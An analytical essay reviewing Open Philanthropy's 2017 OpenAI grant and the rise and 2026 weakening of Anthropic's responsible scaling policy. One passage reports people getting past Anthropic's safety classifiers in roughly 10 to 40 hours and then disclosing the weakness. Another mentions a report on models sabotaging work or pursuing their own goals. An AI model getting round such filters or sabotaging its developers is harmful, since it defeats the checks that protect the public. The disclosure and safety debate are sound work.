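Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning for a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, not tied to any particular project. Open Philanthropy got no shares, and it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the extra research its money would fund. Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, study of future policy problems and good basic research.

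Open Philanthropy thought that a few leading AI organisations would be essential to making safety research respectable, and that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It considered OpenAI fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within 20 years. It found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred being close to such an organisation and able to react to backing one line of research. It was also willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. This is hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few big successes make up for the rest.

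Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also said it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates based largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It consulted other laboratories and safety groups as well, but did not publish what they said.

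### Three questions for later

Open Philanthropy promised to review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, and how far the two agreed about the risks. A good deal has happened since:

| When | What happened |
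|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces the grant and Karnofsky's board seat |
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm, with a cap on investors' returns, inside the nonprofit |
| 2021 | Karnofsky leaves the board; Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joins it |
| November 2023 | The board removes Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman soon returns and Toner leaves |
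| 2025 | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to shareholders |

OpenAI's importance is the easiest of these matters to judge. In May 2026, KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put the company's value at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for spotting OpenAI's potential when the company was small.

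The evidence is much less favourable on whether OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described them as highly aligned with its own values and knew of no clear disagreements, although it expected some later. Six years later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. The board cited candour rather than safety, but the two can overlap. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She said she didn't believe he was telling the truth.

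Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes the 2025 restructuring, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. An earlier plan would have sidelined the nonprofit, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted. Under the final terms, the foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But it gave up its exclusive claim to govern any AGI OpenAI builds, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The surviving protections seem to owe more to the two attorneys general than to Open Philanthropy's 2017 board seat.

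The most important question in judging the grant is whether the partnership changed anything, and the public has almost no evidence about that. OpenAI created its for-profit arm while Karnofsky was a director, and he may have opposed it, supported it, or helped to win the cap on returns. Someone who had read messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky reported that he kept pressing the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher said that the board seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Both accounts may be true, but outsiders can't check either.

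Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published any of the reviews it promised. Its web page about the grant had no update as of July 2025. It also doesn't seem to have renewed the grant, but we can infer little from that about what it concluded, because OpenAI began taking far larger sums from Microsoft in 2019.

### Fowler's argument

In 2024 Stephen Fowler argued online that the people behind the grant should lose their influence. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

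1. OpenAI is increasingly clearly failing to give safety enough priority over building more capable AI.
2. This was the default outcome, because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power.
3. Decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing of their own at stake.
4. Therefore nobody involved in recommending the grant should take part in decisions about AI safety again.

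Fowler named Karnofsky and Christiano in particular, and suggested that objective outsiders might need to re-examine every major decision they had contributed to.

The conclusion also assumes that the grant was a terrible decision, and OpenAI's conduct doesn't establish that. If OpenAI was always likely to neglect safety, that was a reason not to help it grow, but also a reason to want someone on its board who cared about safety. Which reason is stronger depends on how much one director could change and how much the grant would help OpenAI.

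Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Fowler had to show that the grant was obviously bad when it was made, and hadn't come close. He pointed out that after the board removed Altman, bettors on prediction markets saw a real chance that he would not return. Had he stayed away, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than the average bettor did. But if the result depended on a few chaotic days in 2023, it is still weak evidence about the quality of a decision made in 2017.

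Shlegeris also stressed that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, not to speed up OpenAI. Influence was certainly the main aim, but Open Philanthropy also wrote that supporting OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. In its published reasoning, it never discussed whether the money might bring dangerous AI closer, an objection critics raised within weeks of the announcement.

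### What critics said in 2017

Fowler's second premise is partly a claim about what people could have foreseen. Open Philanthropy itself cited one early warning, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which questioned OpenAI's founding idea of spreading AI as widely as possible. The essay argued that sharing works well if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but that otherwise the most careless person in the world may be the first to use it.

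In spring 2017, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a strong competitor would push DeepMind to hurry when it could otherwise have taken time to check its work. He also argued that OpenAI would help other competitors catch up by publishing its results, and that even if neither organisation's research led to superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups working on long-run safety.

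Christiano replied in the essay's comments. He agreed that each additional group makes coordination harder, but thought that adding one with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to improve matters. He saw the real disagreement as whether OpenAI would be more strongly committed than others to making AI go well. He also agreed that OpenAI wasn't yet investing much in alignment.

Another commenter, Sarah Constantin, worried about accountability. A funder that gives to the most effective organisations can publish its comparison of them, but one that gives to gain influence will struggle to show what it achieved, because it uses that influence in private. She added that from the outside, a record grant to the employer of Karnofsky's friends and housemates looked like nepotism.

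These worries came true to very different degrees:

| Worry in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will set off a race with DeepMind | A race did develop, but between many companies, and nobody knows how much of it OpenAI caused |
| OpenAI will give dangerous research to careless people | OpenAI became more secretive, and Musk's lawyer attacked it in court for failing to share its technology |
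| Long-run safety groups will find it harder to raise money | Open Philanthropy's own funding for AI safety and security grew rapidly |
| Outsiders won't be able to tell what the influence achieved | They still can't |

Even the worry about a race is hard to accept fully. Other commenters told Hoffman that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already serious competitors, and that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had done more than OpenAI to alarm governments in Asia. Constantin's objection holds up best, and it is about the kind of grant this was, regardless of who received it.

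None of these objections depended on OpenAI becoming a business, as Fowler's case mainly does. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it got the money. Commercial pressure arrived quickly. By autumn 2017, according to a timeline OpenAI published, Musk was demanding majority ownership of a planned for-profit company. From then on a director had good reason to press for stronger protections, but Open Philanthropy didn't have that evidence in March.

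Hoffman was also less certain than Fowler. His longer essay from the same spring, *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, objected that Open Philanthropy was buying control over an organisation without having shown that its earlier programmes produced good results. He argued that outsiders should wait for results before trusting the funder with more. But he saw good, narrow reasons to expect a small improvement at OpenAI, and wrote that he wasn't even sure the grant was a bad thing for Open Philanthropy to do. The grant is hard to call obviously terrible when its most persistent critic was unsure.

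The lack of louder protest doesn't prove that informed people approved, though. One person recalled in 2024 being a newcomer who would have been inclined to object, but assumed that respected, more experienced people had reasons they couldn't share. Habryka's warning about information cascades applies here, because a funder that supports much of a field can easily mistake deference for agreement.

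### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

OpenAI had been running for more than a year before the grant, so Open Philanthropy didn't create it. Whether the $30 million sped up its work is harder to say. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the sum was too small to matter, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman therefore thought that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement rather than its money.

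Readers objected at the time that pledged money is not the same as money received, and they were right. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk, then OpenAI's biggest backer, testified that he gave about $38 million in all. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was roughly a third of that year's budget. Hoffman had already argued that if the grant were a large share of the budget, it would substantially enlarge an organisation he considered dangerous.

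How much an extra $30 million helps depends on what else there is to spend. One critic compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result that brings in big investors. The chance of at least one such result in n draws is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose each $1 million buys OpenAI one attempt with a 1% chance of success. With the full $1 billion, it could make 1,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed, so the 30 more funded by the grant would make almost no difference. With $100 million, it would have a 63% chance of success, and the grant would raise that to 73%. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why the missing pledges matter.

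The comparison leaves out what OpenAI would have done without the grant. The person who reviewed the old messages thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that the other donors would have given more. In the first case, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit a little longer. This account comes from someone close to the funder, and nobody else has published the evidence, but it is at least as plausible as the claim that the grant made OpenAI's success possible.

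The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Fowler thought the relationship had led people to take jobs at OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that the people who worked there out of concern for the long-term future had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had. The defender didn't think the grant was the reason most of them worked there, and still judged it very good because of the influence it bought. Neither the influence nor the speed-up has been measured, so someone with slightly different guesses could reach the opposite conclusion.

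### Losing the seat

On another view, the grant was a reasonable way to buy a board seat, and Open Philanthropy's mistake was failing to keep it. Karnofsky left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Critics in 2017 had feared that the same personal ties would make him too friendly to OpenAI.

Toner's arrival kept someone with links to Open Philanthropy on the board for two more years. By one observer's count, about half the board members at the start of 2023 were concerned with AI safety, and a year later none were. Anyone who thinks losing those board members was the real error has to blame decisions that Karnofsky and Christiano didn't make, such as how the directors handled Altman's removal.

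But the original plan had a weakness here too. Open Philanthropy expected to shape an organisation that might become enormously important, possibly 20 years later, but it paid for three years and published no plan for keeping its influence once OpenAI had richer backers. A board also has limited power when researchers can easily find other jobs, because it can dismiss a chief executive but can't make the staff stay. In 2023, staff protests helped to bring Altman back. One of Hoffman's readers had mentioned in 2017 that OpenAI had just lost a prominent researcher to Google Brain.

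### Karnofsky's defence

In January 2023, ten months before the board removed Altman, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that might do harm, such as the one to OpenAI, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself, but he found it highly debatable that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

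Karnofsky gave no example of a precedent or a decision he had influenced, so Patel's listeners had only his word that the grant had brought benefits. He had an interest in defending his own grant, although his wife's position at Anthropic also gave him a reason to think badly of OpenAI. The later events weaken his comparison with a less careful company, but they don't refute it, because nobody knows how such a company would have behaved.

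He also described his job as finding ten things to try and having nine of them fail embarrassingly, in case the tenth makes up for them all. That is a fair defence of a grant that achieves nothing, but a weaker one of a grant that may do damage. A failed project normally costs only the money, whereas a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology can leave the world worse off than if the funder had done nothing. Karnofsky seemed to recognise this difference, as he said it would be irresponsible to enter a field on a mistaken theory when a little more homework would have exposed the mistake. By that standard, the lack of any public discussion of acceleration in 2017 counts against Open Philanthropy, unless its staff had examined it privately.

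### Reviewing a failure without blame

Several people who answered Fowler thought the call for punishment would make it harder to find out what had gone wrong. Google's engineers review serious failures on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, a practice borrowed from medicine and aviation. They look for causes in the way people worked, such as missing information or a check that nobody made. If staff expect the review to end in dismissals, they have a strong reason to hide the details that would help most.

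Another argument against firing grant-makers over one large, visible failure is that others would then choose safe projects and ignore the risky ones that hits-based giving exists to find. Hardly anyone would notice the good grants they passed up. The funder would also lose what the fired staff had learned from the mistake.

Fowler's supporters replied, with good reason, that blameless reviews work at Google because managers can order them and make people answer questions. Nobody has that authority over a large private funder, and many of the people who understand its work best depend on its money. Outside criticism is one of the few pressures on it, so if critics hold back to allow a frank review, they should eventually get to see it.

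The argument against blame is also an argument for publishing an account of the grant, which wouldn't require anyone to confess to a moral failing. Confidentiality may prevent Karnofsky from revealing what happened in board meetings, but it wouldn't prevent Open Philanthropy from explaining how the partnership changed its own thinking, a question it had promised to ask. It could say what it had expected from the board seat, whether it had considered the risk of speeding OpenAI up, and why it didn't renew the grant. If staff attached any of their usual dated predictions to the grant, it could publish those and their scores.

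### The decision and the people

Given what Open Philanthropy could know in March 2017, the grant was a defensible gamble that it had examined too little in public. It was right about OpenAI's importance, and it was sensible to want a board seat. But even then, it was clear that Open Philanthropy had relied on advisers who worked for OpenAI and hadn't explained how it would keep its influence or why the risk of speeding up AI development was acceptable. The influence didn't last, and its remaining value depends on private achievements that outsiders can't assess. The plan was a disappointment, but this doesn't show that the world would have been safer without it.

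The case against the people involved is weaker than the case against the decision. Careful people could have taken the same gamble, and it came fairly close to ending differently, so it can't justify excluding everyone involved from later decisions. They also had different degrees of responsibility. Karnofsky led the organisation that proposed the grant and took the OpenAI board seat himself, whereas Christiano was a technical adviser, and outsiders don't know what part he played in the decision. Neither of them alone is responsible for OpenAI's conduct in 2023 or 2025.

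The record supports some narrower doubts. Open Philanthropy promised to check its own work and then gave the public no result, so its next promise of that kind deserves less weight, whoever makes it on its behalf. Karnofsky, who has since worked on Anthropic's safety policy, has seen how quickly influence from inside a company can disappear. If Coefficient Giving or anyone else recommends placing safety-minded people inside an AI company, officials should ask how those people will keep their influence once the company no longer needs the funder's money, and who outside the company will find out what they achieved.

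## Did the advice to rely on companies' if-then safety commitments hold up?

By 2023 Karnofsky and Christiano, whom Fowler later blamed for the OpenAI grant, were recommending a way to influence AI companies without a board seat. Companies would publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific safety measure, or to pause, if their AI reaches a specific capability. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company document that sets out these commitments for increasingly capable models. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause in a rewrite of the policy, and critics accused it of breaking its word.

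### The case for RSPs

METR, known at the time as ARC Evals, made the case a week after Anthropic's announcement. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits Christiano with much of the thinking and Karnofsky with help on the framing, a good RSP has five parts:

1. Limits: the company names the test results that would show a model is, or might be, too dangerous for its present protections.
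2. Protections: it states what it would need in place to handle such a model.
3. Evaluation: it tests its models often enough to get early warning.
4. Response: if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, the company stops improving its models until they are.
5. Accountability: outsiders can check that the company does all this, and it doesn't change the policy hastily or in secret.

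For example, if a model could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the company would have to withhold it until it had filters that users couldn't get around. The company would also have to stop building more models like it until its security was good enough to prevent theft.

METR hoped if-then commitments would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would halt only where danger appeared.

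In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could cut the risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold, if companies implemented them effectively. He expected even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's to raise the chance of a pause if safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky wrote that October that if it were up to him the world would pause at once, but that RSPs were a good compromise with people who saw less danger. He disclosed a financial interest, through his wife, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) put the argument to a policy audience through the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

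Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He told people campaigning for a pause that good RSPs were a necessary first step, and that they should ask companies to include conditions for a pause in their RSPs.

These people were making four different claims:

| Claim | How its supporters put it |
|---|---|
| Companies will adopt RSPs | METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a "reasonably strong" RSP within a few months |
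| RSPs will improve safeguards | A company that must meet a standard before it can continue will put staff and money into meeting it |
| RSPs will lead to regulation | Companies will try out tests and protections, and governments can then require them |
| RSPs will cause a pause if safeguards fall behind | Christiano thought they made one more likely; Hubinger presented them as the right way to get one |

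### Warnings at the time

METR's page warns that voluntary commitments won't be enough and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. That wording dates from October 26, when METR edited the page a month after publishing it because readers feared people would treat RSPs as a replacement for laws. The warning came early, but officials who read the first version didn't see it in that form.

METR also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky suggests a looser version, in which a company may stop complying if a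 rival that ignores the rules is close to overtaking it.

Some other warnings were quite specific. METR said the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was very new and might not give reliable early warnings. Anthropic's policy envisaged securing later models against theft by a determined state, which Christiano expected to be extremely difficult. He also pointed out that Anthropic could change the policy with its own board's approval, and said effective independent oversight would be better.

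Critics did not think the caveats were enough. The essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argued that the approach would do harm by default, and proposed building on the risk management that other industries already use. A reader of Christiano's post called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that even tests that worked almost perfectly would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from the same period, one participant described Anthropic's policy as "basically an RSP IOU" on the most important questions, because it left the safeguards for the most dangerous models undecided. Others worried that governments looking for something to do about AI would settle for RSPs and lose interest in stricter rules.

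### Adoption

METR's forecast about adoption came true, but it was easy. Anthropic had already published its policy, so only one more developer had to adopt one. METR had also been advising several parties on RSPs, so it was well placed to know who else might adopt one. In a review of how its policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

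METR didn't precisely define "reasonably strong", so whether those frameworks qualified is open to interpretation. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework lacked the "then" part of an if-then commitment. Karnofsky noted that year that it didn't specify which safeguards went with which capabilities, and left the company to decide case by case.

By September 2024, sixteen companies had said they would have such a framework in time for a 2025 summit in France. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment on GovAI's research blog, counts twelve companies with one, including Anthropic. On that count, at least four of the sixteen still had none a year after the summit.

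### Safeguards

The best evidence that RSPs improve safeguards comes from Anthropic. Its policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

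Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP, believes the company wouldn't have achieved this without a similar policy. The filters needed help from teams with different managers and priorities, and they annoyed customers whenever they blocked a harmless request. A published standard gave people a reason to put up with this. Karnofsky saw the process from inside, so his account deserves some weight, but he was judging a policy he had helped to invent.

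It is less clear how much protection the filters give. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of this debate took place, estimated that tricking a model into answering a particular dangerous question takes about ten hours. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters didn't cover. But the people behind that example said they later got past the biology filters too, in roughly 40 hours of work, and then reported the weakness so that it could be fixed. An attacker who spends months on a weapon could probably spare 40 hours, though repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

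Anthropic also changed its own requirements. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand, according to its public change log. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the amendment a minor revision. In 2024 it had admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. These changes are small and may be sensible, but they show that the company could meet a requirement partly by rewriting it.

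### Regulation

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for leading developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the principles behind responsible scaling policies (RSPs) helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for the rules. So the advisers were right that governments would copy the form of an RSP.

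Governments have been much slower to copy the demanding parts. Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. One reader objected that, under the EU's Code, companies should already proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. That looks like an if-then rule, but the companies are the first to judge what is acceptable, using frameworks they wrote.

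METR and its critics both foresaw that laws would follow what companies were already doing. METR considered this a benefit, while the critics feared it would crowd out stronger measures. The laws that passed fit both views, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without RSPs to copy. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety moved to plans based on tests and commitments, when some of it could have gone into campaigning for limits on AI development. Others in the field think he overstates the shift. Karnofsky replies that governments have shown even less interest in an immediate pause, so such a campaign would probably have failed too.

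### Version 3.0

Anthropic always left itself some way out of its commitments, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened:

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic could go ahead without the promised safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
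| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer promises the most demanding safeguards, or a pause, and recommends those safeguards to the whole industry |

The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months on how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets Anthropic cut sensitive details from the published reports and requires outside review only in limited circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report. Both were easier than making a model safe from theft by a state, which is now only a recommendation.

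One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for the rewrite is that its tests turned out to be ambiguous. Karnofsky's 2024 paper helps to explain why. Nobody can run the complete test with novices and a real weapon, so companies use much easier ones, such as biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, and the company has a newer model by the time a long laboratory trial finishes.

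Anthropic also says that governments moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness, so the help it had hoped for didn't come. It adds that some safeguards may be impossible for one company alone, and quotes RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

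Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought burdens he thought unreasonable, so people had a reason to argue that it hadn't. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It published a report on sabotage by the model anyway, but version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Outsiders can't tell whether the incentive affected the decision about Opus 4.6, and Karnofsky doesn't say that it did.

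Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause. They think it was better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't pause and to publish more about its risks. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They make a good case for candour in 2026, but they assume that Anthropic wouldn't have paused, which the 2023 advice had left open.

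In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the change early, but still calls the change a broken promise. He argues that people had relied on the commitments and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He thinks Anthropic should now say that it "intends" to do things, since it has shown that it can withdraw a commitment. In response to Karnofsky's point that laws mostly require what companies already do, he objects that, if so, a company that stops promising to pause makes a law on pausing less likely.

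### Hubinger, Habryka and the market

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. Anthropic could always revise the RSP under its terms, but its employees often spoke as if the commitments were fixed. In October 2023 a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it, and quoted the RSP's commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures.

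Habryka sided with the critic. He argued that the security conditions were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger thought there was a "reasonable chance" that they would, and suggested a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price gives a rough probability. Habryka set one up the same month.

Traders in the market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments ... cause them to pause scaling* bet on whether the commitments, as they stood on October 28, 2023, would delay Anthropic's work on more powerful models by at least a month. Hubinger and Habryka would decide the outcome together, and if they disagreed, Habryka would ask five named people in turn. The third was Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite. Habryka also said he would count it as a no if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that weren't clearly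 stronger. The rules are unusually careful, though one trader pointed out that a month's delay and a token improvement would still count as a yes.

One saved copy of the prediction market shows a 21% chance of a pause, and a copy with more betting shows 11%. Mowshowitz reports that the chance was near zero by April 2026. The market was due to close when Anthropic reached ASL-4, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions that level.

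The lack of a pause is only mild evidence against Hubinger's forecast. Suppose "reasonable chance" meant 30%, and Habryka would have said 3%. Someone who thought the two figures equally credible in 2023 should still give Hubinger's a 42% chance of being the better one (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.97) ≈ 0.42).

In 2026 Habryka cited the old exchange as proof that Anthropic's staff had presented the RSP as binding, and said employees had told him so more than a dozen times. Hubinger answered that he had only been describing what the text said, and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change it. He added that RSPs had always depended on becoming law, and that people should now expect less of them because that had become very unlikely.

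Habryka's argument is stronger. The critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and a reader would naturally have taken Hubinger's reply as an answer. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks this quotation is a weak example, but he agrees that the company and many of its staff, including him, made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, which he calls poor judgement. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of people making important plans because of the promise. If few people relied on it, it may have done less harm, but it could still have been broken.

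### Who saw it coming?

After Anthropic rewrote its RSP, several critics said they had known all along. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never had any faith in the policy. He said he had been right to call it empty and asked people to update their views accordingly.

In an online discussion, one reader was willing to do so but wanted to see where Yudkowsky had said this beforehand. With help from an AI research tool, the reader searched Yudkowsky's posts, a recent book and publications from his institute. They contained arguments that companies won't give up the money at stake and that tests can't prove a model safe, but no prediction that Anthropic would abandon its policy. Another participant remembered a long conversation at a 2024 conference in which Yudkowsky made several predictions of this kind to Anthropic staff,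 in front of thirty or more people.

That testimony is worth something, and the reader agreed that anyone who had been in the room should give Yudkowsky credit. People who weren't there don't know his exact words, how sure he was, or whether he also made predictions that evening that didn't come true. Two years later, ten witnesses would probably each remember it slightly differently. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has the same problem to a lesser degree, because people can at least read it.

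Some critics recorded their doubts beforehand. Mowshowitz had bet on the market against a pause, and Mikhail Samin published an essay calling Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025, three months before the rewrite. The closest prediction of what happened is in a comment written while METR was still called ARC, so in 2023. Its writer thought voluntary RSPs were plainly insufficient because competition would make it hard for any company to pause for more than a few months.

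Habryka's public comments from October 2023 also count in his favour, but they don't match later events perfectly. He argued that the security requirements were too easy to force a pause. He was right about ASL-3, but Anthropic dropped the pause because the later requirements were too hard. Habryka says he also repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company would never achieve security against states and would change the requirement first. That would be a more impressive prediction, and he says he made it online as well as in conversation.

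Supporters of the rewrite should face the same test. Williams and Freund write that they were less troubled than others partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely. If they had published that view while Anthropic was still promising to pause, officials could have used it.

### A failed forecast, a failed experiment or a broken promise?

The advisers' forecasts were most accurate about whether companies would adopt if-then commitments and least accurate about whether they would pause when those commitments required it. Anthropic changed its policy before its safeguards had officially fallen behind, so the condition for pausing was never met. But it withdrew the promise to pause because keeping it would have been too burdensome, which is fairly good evidence that it would not have paused.

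The advisers had written about most of the obstacles themselves. METR had doubts about the tests, and Christiano had doubts about security and about who could change the policy. Their mistake was to leave these doubts out of the estimate that officials were likely to remember. Christiano's tenfold reduction in risk applied only to very good RSPs that companies implemented effectively, and he said his main concern was whether companies would do this. He gave no probability that they would. If he had put it at 10%, and RSPs did nothing otherwise, the expected reduction in risk would have been 0.1 × 90% = 9%, rather than 90%. That might still have made RSPs worth recommending.

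METR had also described RSPs as practice for later rules, and Thomas considers them a partial success in that role. Precise thresholds set years ahead worked badly, and it was better to learn this from a company's policy than from a law that would have been hard to repeal. The trial also showed that Anthropic would build expensive filters because its policy required them, but wouldn't keep a promise to stop while its competitors continued. However, nobody said in 2023 what would count as failure or when to try something else. Anthropic also called its undertakings commitments, and people don't usually base career decisions on an experiment.

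Anthropic is responsible for breaking its promise. METR and Christiano couldn't make the company keep it, and they had said that voluntary promises weren't enough. But METR hoped a good RSP would signal how a company would behave, and both bear some responsibility for encouraging others to treat RSPs that way. An official has reason to trust them somewhat less on what companies will do under pressure, but their record on this question gives her little reason to doubt METR's measurements of what AI models can do.

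Karnofsky's position is different, because he recommended these commitments from outside and then led the work of removing the most important one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. His writings partly support him, since they stress regulation and allow for escape clauses, and Habryka says Karnofsky was always clear about this in their conversations. But in the Carnegie paper's worked example, a developer that can't put the safeguards in place should not deploy or even store the dangerous model, which likely means pausing development as the danger approaches. An official who read that in 2024 could reasonably have expected companies that made such commitments to stop.

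He still thinks Anthropic might one day be right to pause on its own. He has written a private document about the circumstances that would call for a pause, and says he may make it public. If he published it now, with dates and test results where possible, outsiders could later check whether those circumstances had arrived and what he advised when they did.

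## Did restricting chip exports to China do what its advocates said?

In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best chips to anyone in China, and barred American toolmakers from selling China much of the equipment for making such chips. Some think tanks had recommended restrictions of this kind, while other analysts, sometimes at the same think tanks, predicted that they would backfire. Governments rarely act on AI advice on this scale, so the controls are an unusually good test of advisers' foresight.

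### The advice

Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. They make chips with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

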